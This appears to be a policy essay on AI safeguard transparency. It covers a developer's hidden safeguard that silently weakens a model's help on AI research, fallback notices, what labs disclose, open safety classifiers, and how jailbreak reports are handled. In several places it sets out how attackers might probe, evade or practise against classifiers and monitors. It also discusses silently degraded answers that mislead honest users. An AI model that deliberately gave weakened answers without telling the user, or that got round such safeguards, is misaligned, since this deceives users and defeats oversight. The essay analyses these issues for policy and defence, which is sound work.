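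The attacker would also need to know how good a full-strength answer is. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how hard this would be. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research may struggle to recognise the weakened version. Published benchmark scores would give the attacker a rough idea, but not for every kind of task.

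Secrecy would probably have slowed attackers down, but the ones Anthropic named were among those best able to afford the added expense. A cost of $8,250 might deter a student but would hardly matter to a foreign company that trains frontier models. Such a company can also assign staff to test the answers systematically, which an honest researcher has no reason to do until she suspects they have been changed.

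*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also raises the question of why, if hidden safeguards are harder to get past, Anthropic didn't use one for cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous. One good reason not to is that a hidden safeguard could mislead defenders. A programmer who asked the model to check her own code might receive a deliberately poor review, conclude that the code was safe and publish it with a flaw still in it.

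### What an honest user loses without one

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot secretly gives worse recommendations to anyone it classifies as a rival bookseller. A teacher asks for a good detective story and gets three dull ones. The chatbot may just be bad at recommending detective stories, or it may have wrongly flagged her as a rival because she asked about wholesale prices last week. If it had shown her a notice that she had been flagged, she could have explained who she was, complained to the shop or asked a librarian instead.

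A researcher who gets a poor answer can't estimate how likely it is that the safeguard caused it, because she doesn't know what share of her requests the safeguard affects. Suppose that 5% of the model's full-strength answers are poor, and that every weakened answer is poor. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of her requests, the chance that it caused a given poor answer is about 0.6%. If it affects 30% of them, as it might at an organisation in the targeted group, the chance is about 90%.

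Hidden changes can also produce false scientific results. Suppose a researcher asks a coding assistant to write programs for two ways of training a small model, and the safeguard weakens the assistant's help with only one. That method will look worse than it is. Repeating the experiment won't correct the error if the safeguard acts the same way each time.

Tests of the models themselves have the same problem. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and Mythos 5 scores 88%. The card explains that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and that Opus 4.8 completed those attempts. An outside tester who is notified when a safeguard triggers can count the affected attempts and analyse them separately. If the safeguard silently weakened those attempts instead, the tester would get a lower score without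 knowing why. UK AISI's software for testing models now records which policy area triggered a refusal, which it can do only because the developer supplies that information.

Users may not notice even a switch to a different model unless they are told. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was so good that the reader learned of the switch only from the notice.

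Notices also help the developer find mistakes. The day after Fable 5's release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and saw the request go to the weaker model. A day later the same question got a normal answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says complaints like this helped make Anthropic's earlier filters more precise, and warns that a company could gradually widen a hidden filter without outsiders noticing.

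### What each kind of notice reveals

A developer can respond to a flagged request in several ways. Attackers and honest users see the same response but use it differently.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change | Nothing directly, though many repeated tests may reveal it | Nothing, because she doesn't know about it |
| Bare refusal | This request failed | Rephrase or use another tool, but only guess at the reason |
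| Refusal with a reason | This request failed, and in which policy area | Correct a misunderstanding, appeal or apply for special access |
| Visible fallback | This request failed, and which model took over | Use the weaker answer, knowing that it is weaker |
| General notice only | Some requests of a certain kind get weaker help | Avoid the model for such work, or check every answer |

Anthropic gave a general notice of its hidden safeguard on page 13 of the system card. A prominent notice would have been more honest than the launch announcement, but users still wouldn't have known which answers to distrust. A general notice also puts off people whom the safeguard would never affect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who became very hesitant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

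Of the visible responses, a bare refusal reveals the least, but it already gives an attacker most of what he needs. Adding a reason may also show him which of several filters stopped him, which is the danger McKenzie and colleagues warned about. A developer can reduce that danger by naming the policy area but not the filter. Honest users gain much more from the reason than attackers do. A toxicologist who learns that her request was blocked under a biology policy can apply for special access, whereas one who sees only "request refused" may think the service is broken.

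A fallback gives an attacker about as much information as a refusal does, and it does less harm to everyone else when the safeguard makes a mistake. The size of this benefit depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, close to Fable 5's score. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, it scored 13.4% against Fable 5's 29.3%, so a user with a difficult programming problem might be about half as likely to succeed.

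A developer could also delay the notice, for instance by sending each user a daily list of affected requests. This would greatly slow an automated attack that depends on the result of each attempt, while a researcher could still discard the affected results before publication. Delayed notices would be less useful to a programmer who had already put the weakened code into a product.

### The notices since June

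Anthropic has kept the notices and now uses them for other models too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as of October, users of its apps see a message when the model switches and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the request or send it to another model. They can also report a mistaken block. The notice doesn't always make the cause obvious, because the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web pages that the user didn't write.

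Businesses that build on Anthropic's models get more detail. The late November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber, biology, frontier development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals have no category. The system doesn't name the layer that acted, but an attacker can guess it because the system shows whether the block came before or partway through the answer.

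The notices also have a small gap. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the system may send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers still name the model that wrote them, but they lack the marker that records a switch, so a researcher who counts only markers will undercount the affected answers.

Anthropic now also charges for some blocked requests to discourage large-scale probing. A business pays for a request blocked before any answer appears if the filter concerned biology, frontier development or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same policy for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The charge is probably a weak deterrent by itself. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents.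 At that price, 330,000 blocked requests would cost an attacker about $1,320, compared with $132,000 to replace closed accounts in the earlier example. Honest users also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

However, the charges provide some evidence about Anthropic's warning in June that visible safeguards would block more harmless requests. The company says it bills for the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September, including frontier development. It gives no figures, and the rate for frontier development may still be higher than it was with the hidden safeguard. But if the statement is accurate, Anthropic took only about three months to make a visible version of this filter one of its more precise ones.

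Anthropic's cybersecurity filters have improved less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. But the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

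## What do developers publish about their safeguards, and what do they hold back?

Developers decide much of what they tell the public about their safeguards. When they withhold something, they usually say it is to avoid helping attackers, though they may also want to avoid helping competitors. OpenAI gave both reasons when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would matter more as models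 became more capable of harm. In an interview with The Verge, which downes.ca quotes, he called both reasons "self evident".

These omissions concerned the model more than its safeguards. The same document included a long system card describing tests by outside experts and OpenAI's measures against misuse. OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Little of that further detail became public. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard from a research centre that grades developers' transparency, gives GPT-4 zero for disclosing the size of its training data. Fourteen months after the release, the only evidence the graders could cite was OpenAI's sentence announcing the omissions.

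### Security or competition?

If the bookshop refuses to publish the examples it used to train its filter, an outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether it fears that customers would practise on them or that the bookshop across the street would copy them.

The two motives are easier to tell apart when a detail would help only rivals or only attackers. Knowing what the filter costs to run would interest a rival shop but wouldn't help anyone learn how a novel ends. Knowing how many blocked questions the shop tolerates before it closes an account would help a persistent customer, who could stop one short of the limit, but would be of little use to a rival. A shop that publishes its costs and hides the limit seems to be worried about attackers.

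By this test, OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 looks mainly commercial, as Sutskever said it was. Knowing how many chips trained a model helps a competitor plan, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants the model to explain how to make a bomb. Hiding such details can also serve safety, because a competitor could use them to build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But if the danger comes from competitors, a developer would withhold the same details for safety as for commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell which motive it had.

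Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers suggest that security matters more than competition in its decisions about what to publish. They report how much extra computing the filters need, which is useful to competitors but not to attackers, while the first paper leaves out some details for security reasons. But low computing requirements are also good advertising, so this evidence isn't conclusive. An outsider can judge whether security is a plausible reason for withholding a particular detail, but not whether it was the company's real reason.

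### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose now

OpenAI is much more specific about safeguards today than it was about GPT-4's training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes a section on safeguards that OpenAI calls a public summary of an internal report. The internal report has further details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers", though it may also have withheld details for other reasons.

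According to the summary, Astra's defence against misuse has several parts:

- OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.
- Fast classifiers check every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and pass anything relevant to a slower model that decides whether to block the answer.
- In higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers watches Astra's internal activations. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check takes place.
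- Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of the model's refusals, which covers most of the ambiguous requests that Astra would normally answer.

A competitor could copy this arrangement from the description, and a customer can understand roughly why an answer stopped halfway. An attacker learns that there are several filters to get past, but not what any of them misses. OpenAI doesn't say how many suspicious requests make an account look risky, only that enforcement thresholds vary between products and will change.

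The table compares OpenAI's disclosures for Astra with what Anthropic has published about its Fable models and in its classifier papers.

| Information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | **General terms.** Principles and examples are public; the exact safeguard policies are internal | **Published** for cybersecurity, with examples |
| Training method and data | **General terms.** Names the kinds of data used | **Method published**; some details withheld for security |
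| Classifier design | **General terms** | **Published** for the research systems |
| Classifier weights | **Withheld** for Astra's own monitor; published for a similar model | **Withheld** |
| Thresholds | **General terms** | **General terms.** Says when the safety margin is wider, not by how much |
| Notices | **Published** in some products when a monitor pauses the model for acting outside its instructions | **Published**, usually with the policy area |
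| Test results | **Published** | **Published** |
| Known failures | **General terms.** Reports that testers found new jailbreaks and that it responded | **Published** as classes of attack in the 2026 paper |

The policy row needs some explanation, because both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, which is different from the constitutions Anthropic uses to train classifiers. These documents contain principles rather than the rules a filter applies. For example, the Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should treat teenagers, and OpenAI turns those principles into stricter limits on particular subjects in its safety policies. Someone who reads only the Model Spec won't know exactly where those limits are.

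OpenAI thinks the exact policies would help attackers. Its own red-teamers could read them, along with Astra's private reasoning, and OpenAI says this made jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from the model's responses alone. As in its earlier work with the British and American institutes, it gives no figure for the difference. OpenAI also withholds three scenarios that it uses to test its biological safeguards, each with a different pathogen and attacker, because they "may pose information hazards", though it showed them to selected third parties. This security explanation is easy to believe, because competitors would gain little from the scenarios and a would-be bioterrorist might gain a lot.

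### Test results, including bad ones

The recent cards include some unflattering numbers, even though companies have an incentive to publish flattering ones. OpenAI published both good and bad results from a test of Astra by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra refused 82.9% of dangerous biology requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests in the test, up from 1%.

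Published scores can mislead readers who don't know how a test works. In OpenAI's test with a fixed set of cybersecurity attacks, Astra resisted 91.5% and Sol 59%. For the most severe biology attacks, the figures were 98.2% and 10.3%. OpenAI explains that it had attacker models write these prompts to beat earlier models, so Sol's low scores don't represent ordinary use. It also ran the test without the classifiers that protect the released product.

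In November, OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of two new models after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly. An attacker could infer that the new models are worth trying, but the statement doesn't reveal which attacks had begun to work, and customers who rely on the models' refusals have good reason to want to know about the regressions.

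Anthropic's recent figures are mostly comparisons with its own earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks belong to these two subjects, the three figures imply that cybersecurity caused roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks:

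0.60 × *c* + 0.40 × (1 − *c*) = 0.55, so *c* = 0.75

The published figures don't show how often either model blocks requests. A 55% reduction could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.9%, which users would still notice, or from 0.02% to 0.009%, which hardly any would.

In October, Anthropic also disclosed "self-assessment", a safeguard that users can't see in action. Claude judges each conversation immediately after answering and writes a short private note about any possible harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system has run since June on a large share of Claude's traffic. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations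 that both systems miss.

This disclosure probably does Anthropic little harm. The safeguard doesn't block anything, so it works like Swire's hidden camera, except that Anthropic has made its existence public. Knowing about it may even deter some people. Anthropic admits that the system can miss harmful activity, particularly when users are trying to evade it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also covers internal safeguards, with an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of Claude and a section on what it redacts.

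### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta give away classifiers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion weights, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Businesses can adapt Llama Guard's list of forbidden subjects. Meta has also released AlignmentCheck, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs that a prompt injection has misled it. Releasing these tools for other developers doesn't by itself reveal which filters Google and Meta run on their own chatbots, or how strictly they set them.

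xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them. Anthropic publishes Claude's as well. If the bookshop did this, its customers could read that the chatbot has instructions never to reveal an ending, and they could notice if the shop also told it to recommend the most expensive edition. They still wouldn't know what a separate filter would block.

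### What the Constitutional Classifiers papers leave out

Anthropic's two classifier papers come closest to a published design for a strong commercial safeguard. They describe how to generate training examples from a constitution and how to arrange the filters in stages, in enough detail for another developer to build something similar. Both papers also report how often the filters wrongly refused harmless requests.

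Anthropic hasn't released the trained classifiers, so outsiders can't test attacks on them offline. It also withholds some details of the first system without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how important they are.

Other companies now use related methods. OpenAI introduced its own classifiers based on internal activations with GPT-5.6, several months after Anthropic's second paper. It may have got the idea elsewhere, since the Frontier Model Forum had described such classifiers in June 2025. Still, supporters of publication expect it to spread useful techniques to other developers, and a paper that reports the costs and error rates of a working system makes a technique easier to adopt than a general description does.

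### The published categories for Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
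| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs or existing malware | Allow, and treat blocks as probable false positives |

Anthropic sorts requests by whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the answer. It prohibits help that would benefit attackers far more, even when defenders regularly use the same techniques, such as hiding a program from antivirus software to test whether the antivirus works. Penetration testing is in a different category because security professionals do it every day.

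Finding software flaws appears in two categories. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but let it find the rest because defenders need to repair them. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. In September Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1 would let all users search source code for flaws. Anyone who had kept the July list could see that the policy had become more permissive.

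An attacker who reads the list learns what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, but not where they fail. The list does show which permitted activities are closest to prohibited ones. Analysing malware, for example, is allowed, but improving it isn't. But anybody who works in security could have guessed most of this, and the safety margin exists to catch requests near such boundaries. Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that attackers could infer much of the list with little effort by probing.

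Anthropic gives less detail where detail would help attackers more. It lists some activities that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. It says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. A fraudster therefore can't tell from the list whether another classifier would block him.

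Honest users gain more from the list. A penetration tester can see that she needs the less restricted Mythos model, and Help Net Security reports that her organisation can apply for it through a verification programme. A programmer whose debugging request was blocked can point out that Anthropic counts this as a mistake. The list also gives researchers a standard to test against. If a researcher sends 1,000 ordinary debugging requests and the classifiers block 30, she has measured a 3% error rate by Anthropic's definition. Without the list, Anthropic could reply that it meant to block those requests.

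Later reports give no sign that publishing the list did serious harm. By November, Anthropic said it had cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% in one version without weakening the safeguards. It had also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1 or, according to its system card from later in September, in Opus 5.5. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic is judging its own safeguards and changed the classifiers over the same period. Anyone who found a serious jailbreak with the list's help would also have had good reason to keep quiet.

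### OpenAI's open classifiers

In late October 2025 OpenAI went much further and published the weights of two safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, explains that these classifiers read a written policy and apply it to whatever they check, so a business can change its rules by editing the text. Previously, a business that wanted its own classifier would collect many examples of forbidden content, train on them, and repeat the work whenever its rules changed.

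The bookshop could download one, write "never reveal who committed the murder", and have a working filter that afternoon. It could later protect romantic endings too by adding a sentence. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the tools would probably be useful to small companies that couldn't train their own.

But a customer could download the same classifier and practise evading it without being observed. David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, warned that the release would make it easier to find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Attacks that researchers develop on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so the danger extends beyond businesses that use OpenAI's tools.

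Mavroudis accepted that sharing defences might cause some short-term pain, but argued that it makes them stronger in the long term because experts everywhere can look for weaknesses and repair them. But as with any open-weight model, the repairs don't automatically reach copies that businesses have already downloaded.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave a different defence. He said that determined jailbreakers would probably succeed anyway, and that his team had stumbled on a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. In his view, developers might as well have good tools against less determined people. That argument is reasonable for a bookshop, whose customers won't spend weeks finding out who committed a murder. It is weaker for dangerous subjects, where the best safeguards delay experts and a longer delay is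 valuable. Less determined people can also benefit from offline testing if somebody else posts the results.

When a classifier with public weights reads its rules from a written policy, that policy is a poor substitute for the missing key. Each business can keep its policy secret and change it in minutes, but Nolan describes attacks that make a classifier disregard the policy altogether. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to know the policy's contents.

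John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more worried about OpenAI's influence than about attacks. He argued that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would institutionalise one company's view of what is safe. Wide adoption could also make attacks more profitable, because an attack that fools the shared classifier might work against many businesses at once.

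OpenAI's motives for publishing are as hard to judge as its motives for secrecy. By one estimate that Nolan cites, Anthropic then had 32% of the business market to OpenAI's 25%, partly because of its reputation for strong safeguards. Free classifiers might help OpenAI win over some business customers, but they could still benefit everyone else.

Ten months after the release, OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that the slower model that makes the final blocking decision in Astra's monitor is "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". Attackers could therefore practise on a public model similar to the one that protected what was then OpenAI's most capable model. McKenzie and colleagues advised developers to start from a private model to avoid this.

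OpenAI evidently thinks the rest of the defence makes up for this. It trains the activation classifiers separately for each model, and outsiders don't have them, so an attack that beats the public classifier may still fail on Astra. Before launch, four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though OpenAI showed them which stages of the system had blocked their attempts. So the release hasn't made Astra easy to break, though it may still have helped attackers. To find out, two teams could attack Astra's monitor, only one of which had practised on the public classifier.

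## Who can report a jailbreak, and when may it be published?

Suppose a microbiologist, experimenting at home, finds a way to make a commercial model answer nearly any question about biological weapons. She wants the developer to fix the problem and give her some credit for finding it. She can apply to join the developer's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but she will have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She can also write to a general safety address, post the technique online or tell nobody. If she had found a flaw in ordinary software, she could have reported it privately and kept the right to publish it later.

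### How software flaws become public

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw and keeps quiet for a limited period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. The embargo usually lasts 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). When it ends, the finder may publish, so the vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

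If a flaw affects several vendors, the person reporting it can go to an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 its staff have taken reports, arranged fixes with the affected vendors and published advisories once the fixes were in place. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, a standard identifier that vendors and users recognise, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

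Anthropic follows much the same process when Claude finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher normally checks each finding before the company reports it, and the timeline is shorter if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### The biology bounties

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms cover only biology.

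Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (version of 16 March 2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers. It uses an internal rubric to set the payment, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The April round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to find one would receive the full reward.

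Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need express consent to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so it seems to bind even participants who find no jailbreaks, though that result would reflect well on the safeguards.

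The money may not make up for this. The only universal jailbreak that bounty hunters found against Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours. A researcher who expects to spend that long and gives herself a 5% chance of OpenAI's top reward would earn $25 an hour on average. If her career depends on publications, she might do better elsewhere.

### Outside the bounties

If the microbiologist refuses to sign, or the developer rejects her application, she may still have somewhere to report her jailbreak. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives an email address for jailbreak reports, and the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bounty for software flaws give another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that she has nowhere to disclose it safely. But the 2025 policy excludes red-teaming of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic's promise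 not to sue people who follow the policy may not cover the way she found the jailbreak. She also may not get the acknowledgement within three business days that Anthropic promises to people who report software flaws.

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. The microbiologist's jailbreak might qualify, though she can't know this in advance. In an older version of its security bounty on Bugcrowd, OpenAI explained the exclusion: model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

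Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's exclusion is partial. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three in its bounty, but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

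Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. They can also fill in a form explaining why an answer is illegal in their country, but Google warns that it may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe the jailbreak method, which Google's engineers would need to block the jailbreak itself rather than a single answer.

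xAI directs reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several very harmful answers. One, which he had partly redacted, gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automatic reply and nothing more. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out short of trying the attack again.

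Understaffing could explain the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may also leave reports unanswered because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this influenced xAI. A finder with no deadline to enforce can't do much about an unanswered report.

### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

After the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the programme pays nothing but has much freer terms. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

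| | Biology bounty | Cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. That is plausible, but cyber and biology jailbreaks also differ. Thousands of companies can use a warning about a new kind of cyberattack to protect their own systems, whereas a warning about a biology jailbreak helps hardly anyone except developers and governments. This justifies telling fewer people about a biology jailbreak while it still works, but not an agreement with no end date.

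### Whom does the confidentiality protect?

Developers have good reason to want some secrecy. If someone posts a working jailbreak, any reader can use it before the developer can respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements reduce this danger. The test questions are also sensitive because they show what a developer considers most dangerous. Anthropic has argued that paying well for jailbreaks reported through legitimate channels gives a malicious finder less reason to sell one on the black market.

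Critics reply that the agreements go much further than this requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more to protect companies' reputations than to protect the public, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

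The rule about fixed jailbreaks partly supports this charge. A developer can reasonably keep a prompt secret even after blocking it, since a variation may still get through and the original may still work on another company's model. But suppose a participant wants to say only that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May. Customers would learn that the weakness lasted two months, with almost nothing revealed to attackers. Anthropic could consent to such a statement, so the effect of its rule depends on how often it consents.

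Strict terms can also backfire by driving researchers away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, readers of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One said that the work interested them but that signing was "a lot to ask". Other researchers lose patience and publish without warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products, and they see this as a lesson in what happens when companies threaten researchers or break promises to them.

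### The two-stage proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to take four steps now:

- Limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could alert governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, preferably with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
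- Accept reports all year, on a wide range of harms.
- Share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement for this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much they use it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly taken the third step by now accepting applications to their biology bounties all year. A chemist who finds a way to get a model's help with nerve agents is still not eligible for either bounty, unless her technique also works for biology.

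The second stage is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish their work under their own names. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes take. Participating developers would pay for the rewards.

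Nobody could force a developer to cooperate, but under this arrangement the embargo would end whether or not the developer had acted. The right length for the embargo is hard to choose. Ninety days seems more than enough for a hosted model, which the developer can fix centrally, but no embargo is long enough to protect the existing copies of an open-weight model.

### Legal protection for testers

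Developers' terms of service forbid much of the testing that finds jailbreaks, so a researcher may get into trouble before she has anything to report. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. Replacing suspended accounts soon costs hundreds of dollars when the developer gives no refunds.

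Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Without that promise, a company in the United States could sue under laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. The promise would cover testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, not just for traditional security flaws, and the company couldn't be the sole judge of good faith. Criminals couldn't gain protection merely by claiming to be researchers, since they would have to show that they had followed the rules.

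The promise can't protect testers from prosecution. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are illegal to produce or possess whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue their own guidance and, where appropriate, protect testers.

The technical safe harbour is riskier for the developer because it would protect testers' accounts from suspension. In the earlier example, account bans raised the cost of the UK institute's automated attack from about $330 to more than $132,000. A criminal who obtained an exempt account would avoid nearly all of that added cost. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, give them traceable access and take responsibility for misuse. A company unwilling to delegate vetting could instead offer a transparent appeal after each suspension.

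OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic has changed its policy less, and in May 2026 it still reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith under its public bounty program.

In 2025 a larger group of 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended that testers submit standard reports, and that developers protect testers with safe harbours and set up programmes to coordinate the handling of flaws that affect several systems. The group also drafted legal language that companies could adopt unchanged, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

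### One report for many developers

The same line of work led to FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Few forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, though the people who handle reports said they needed to know this to decide which to deal with first.

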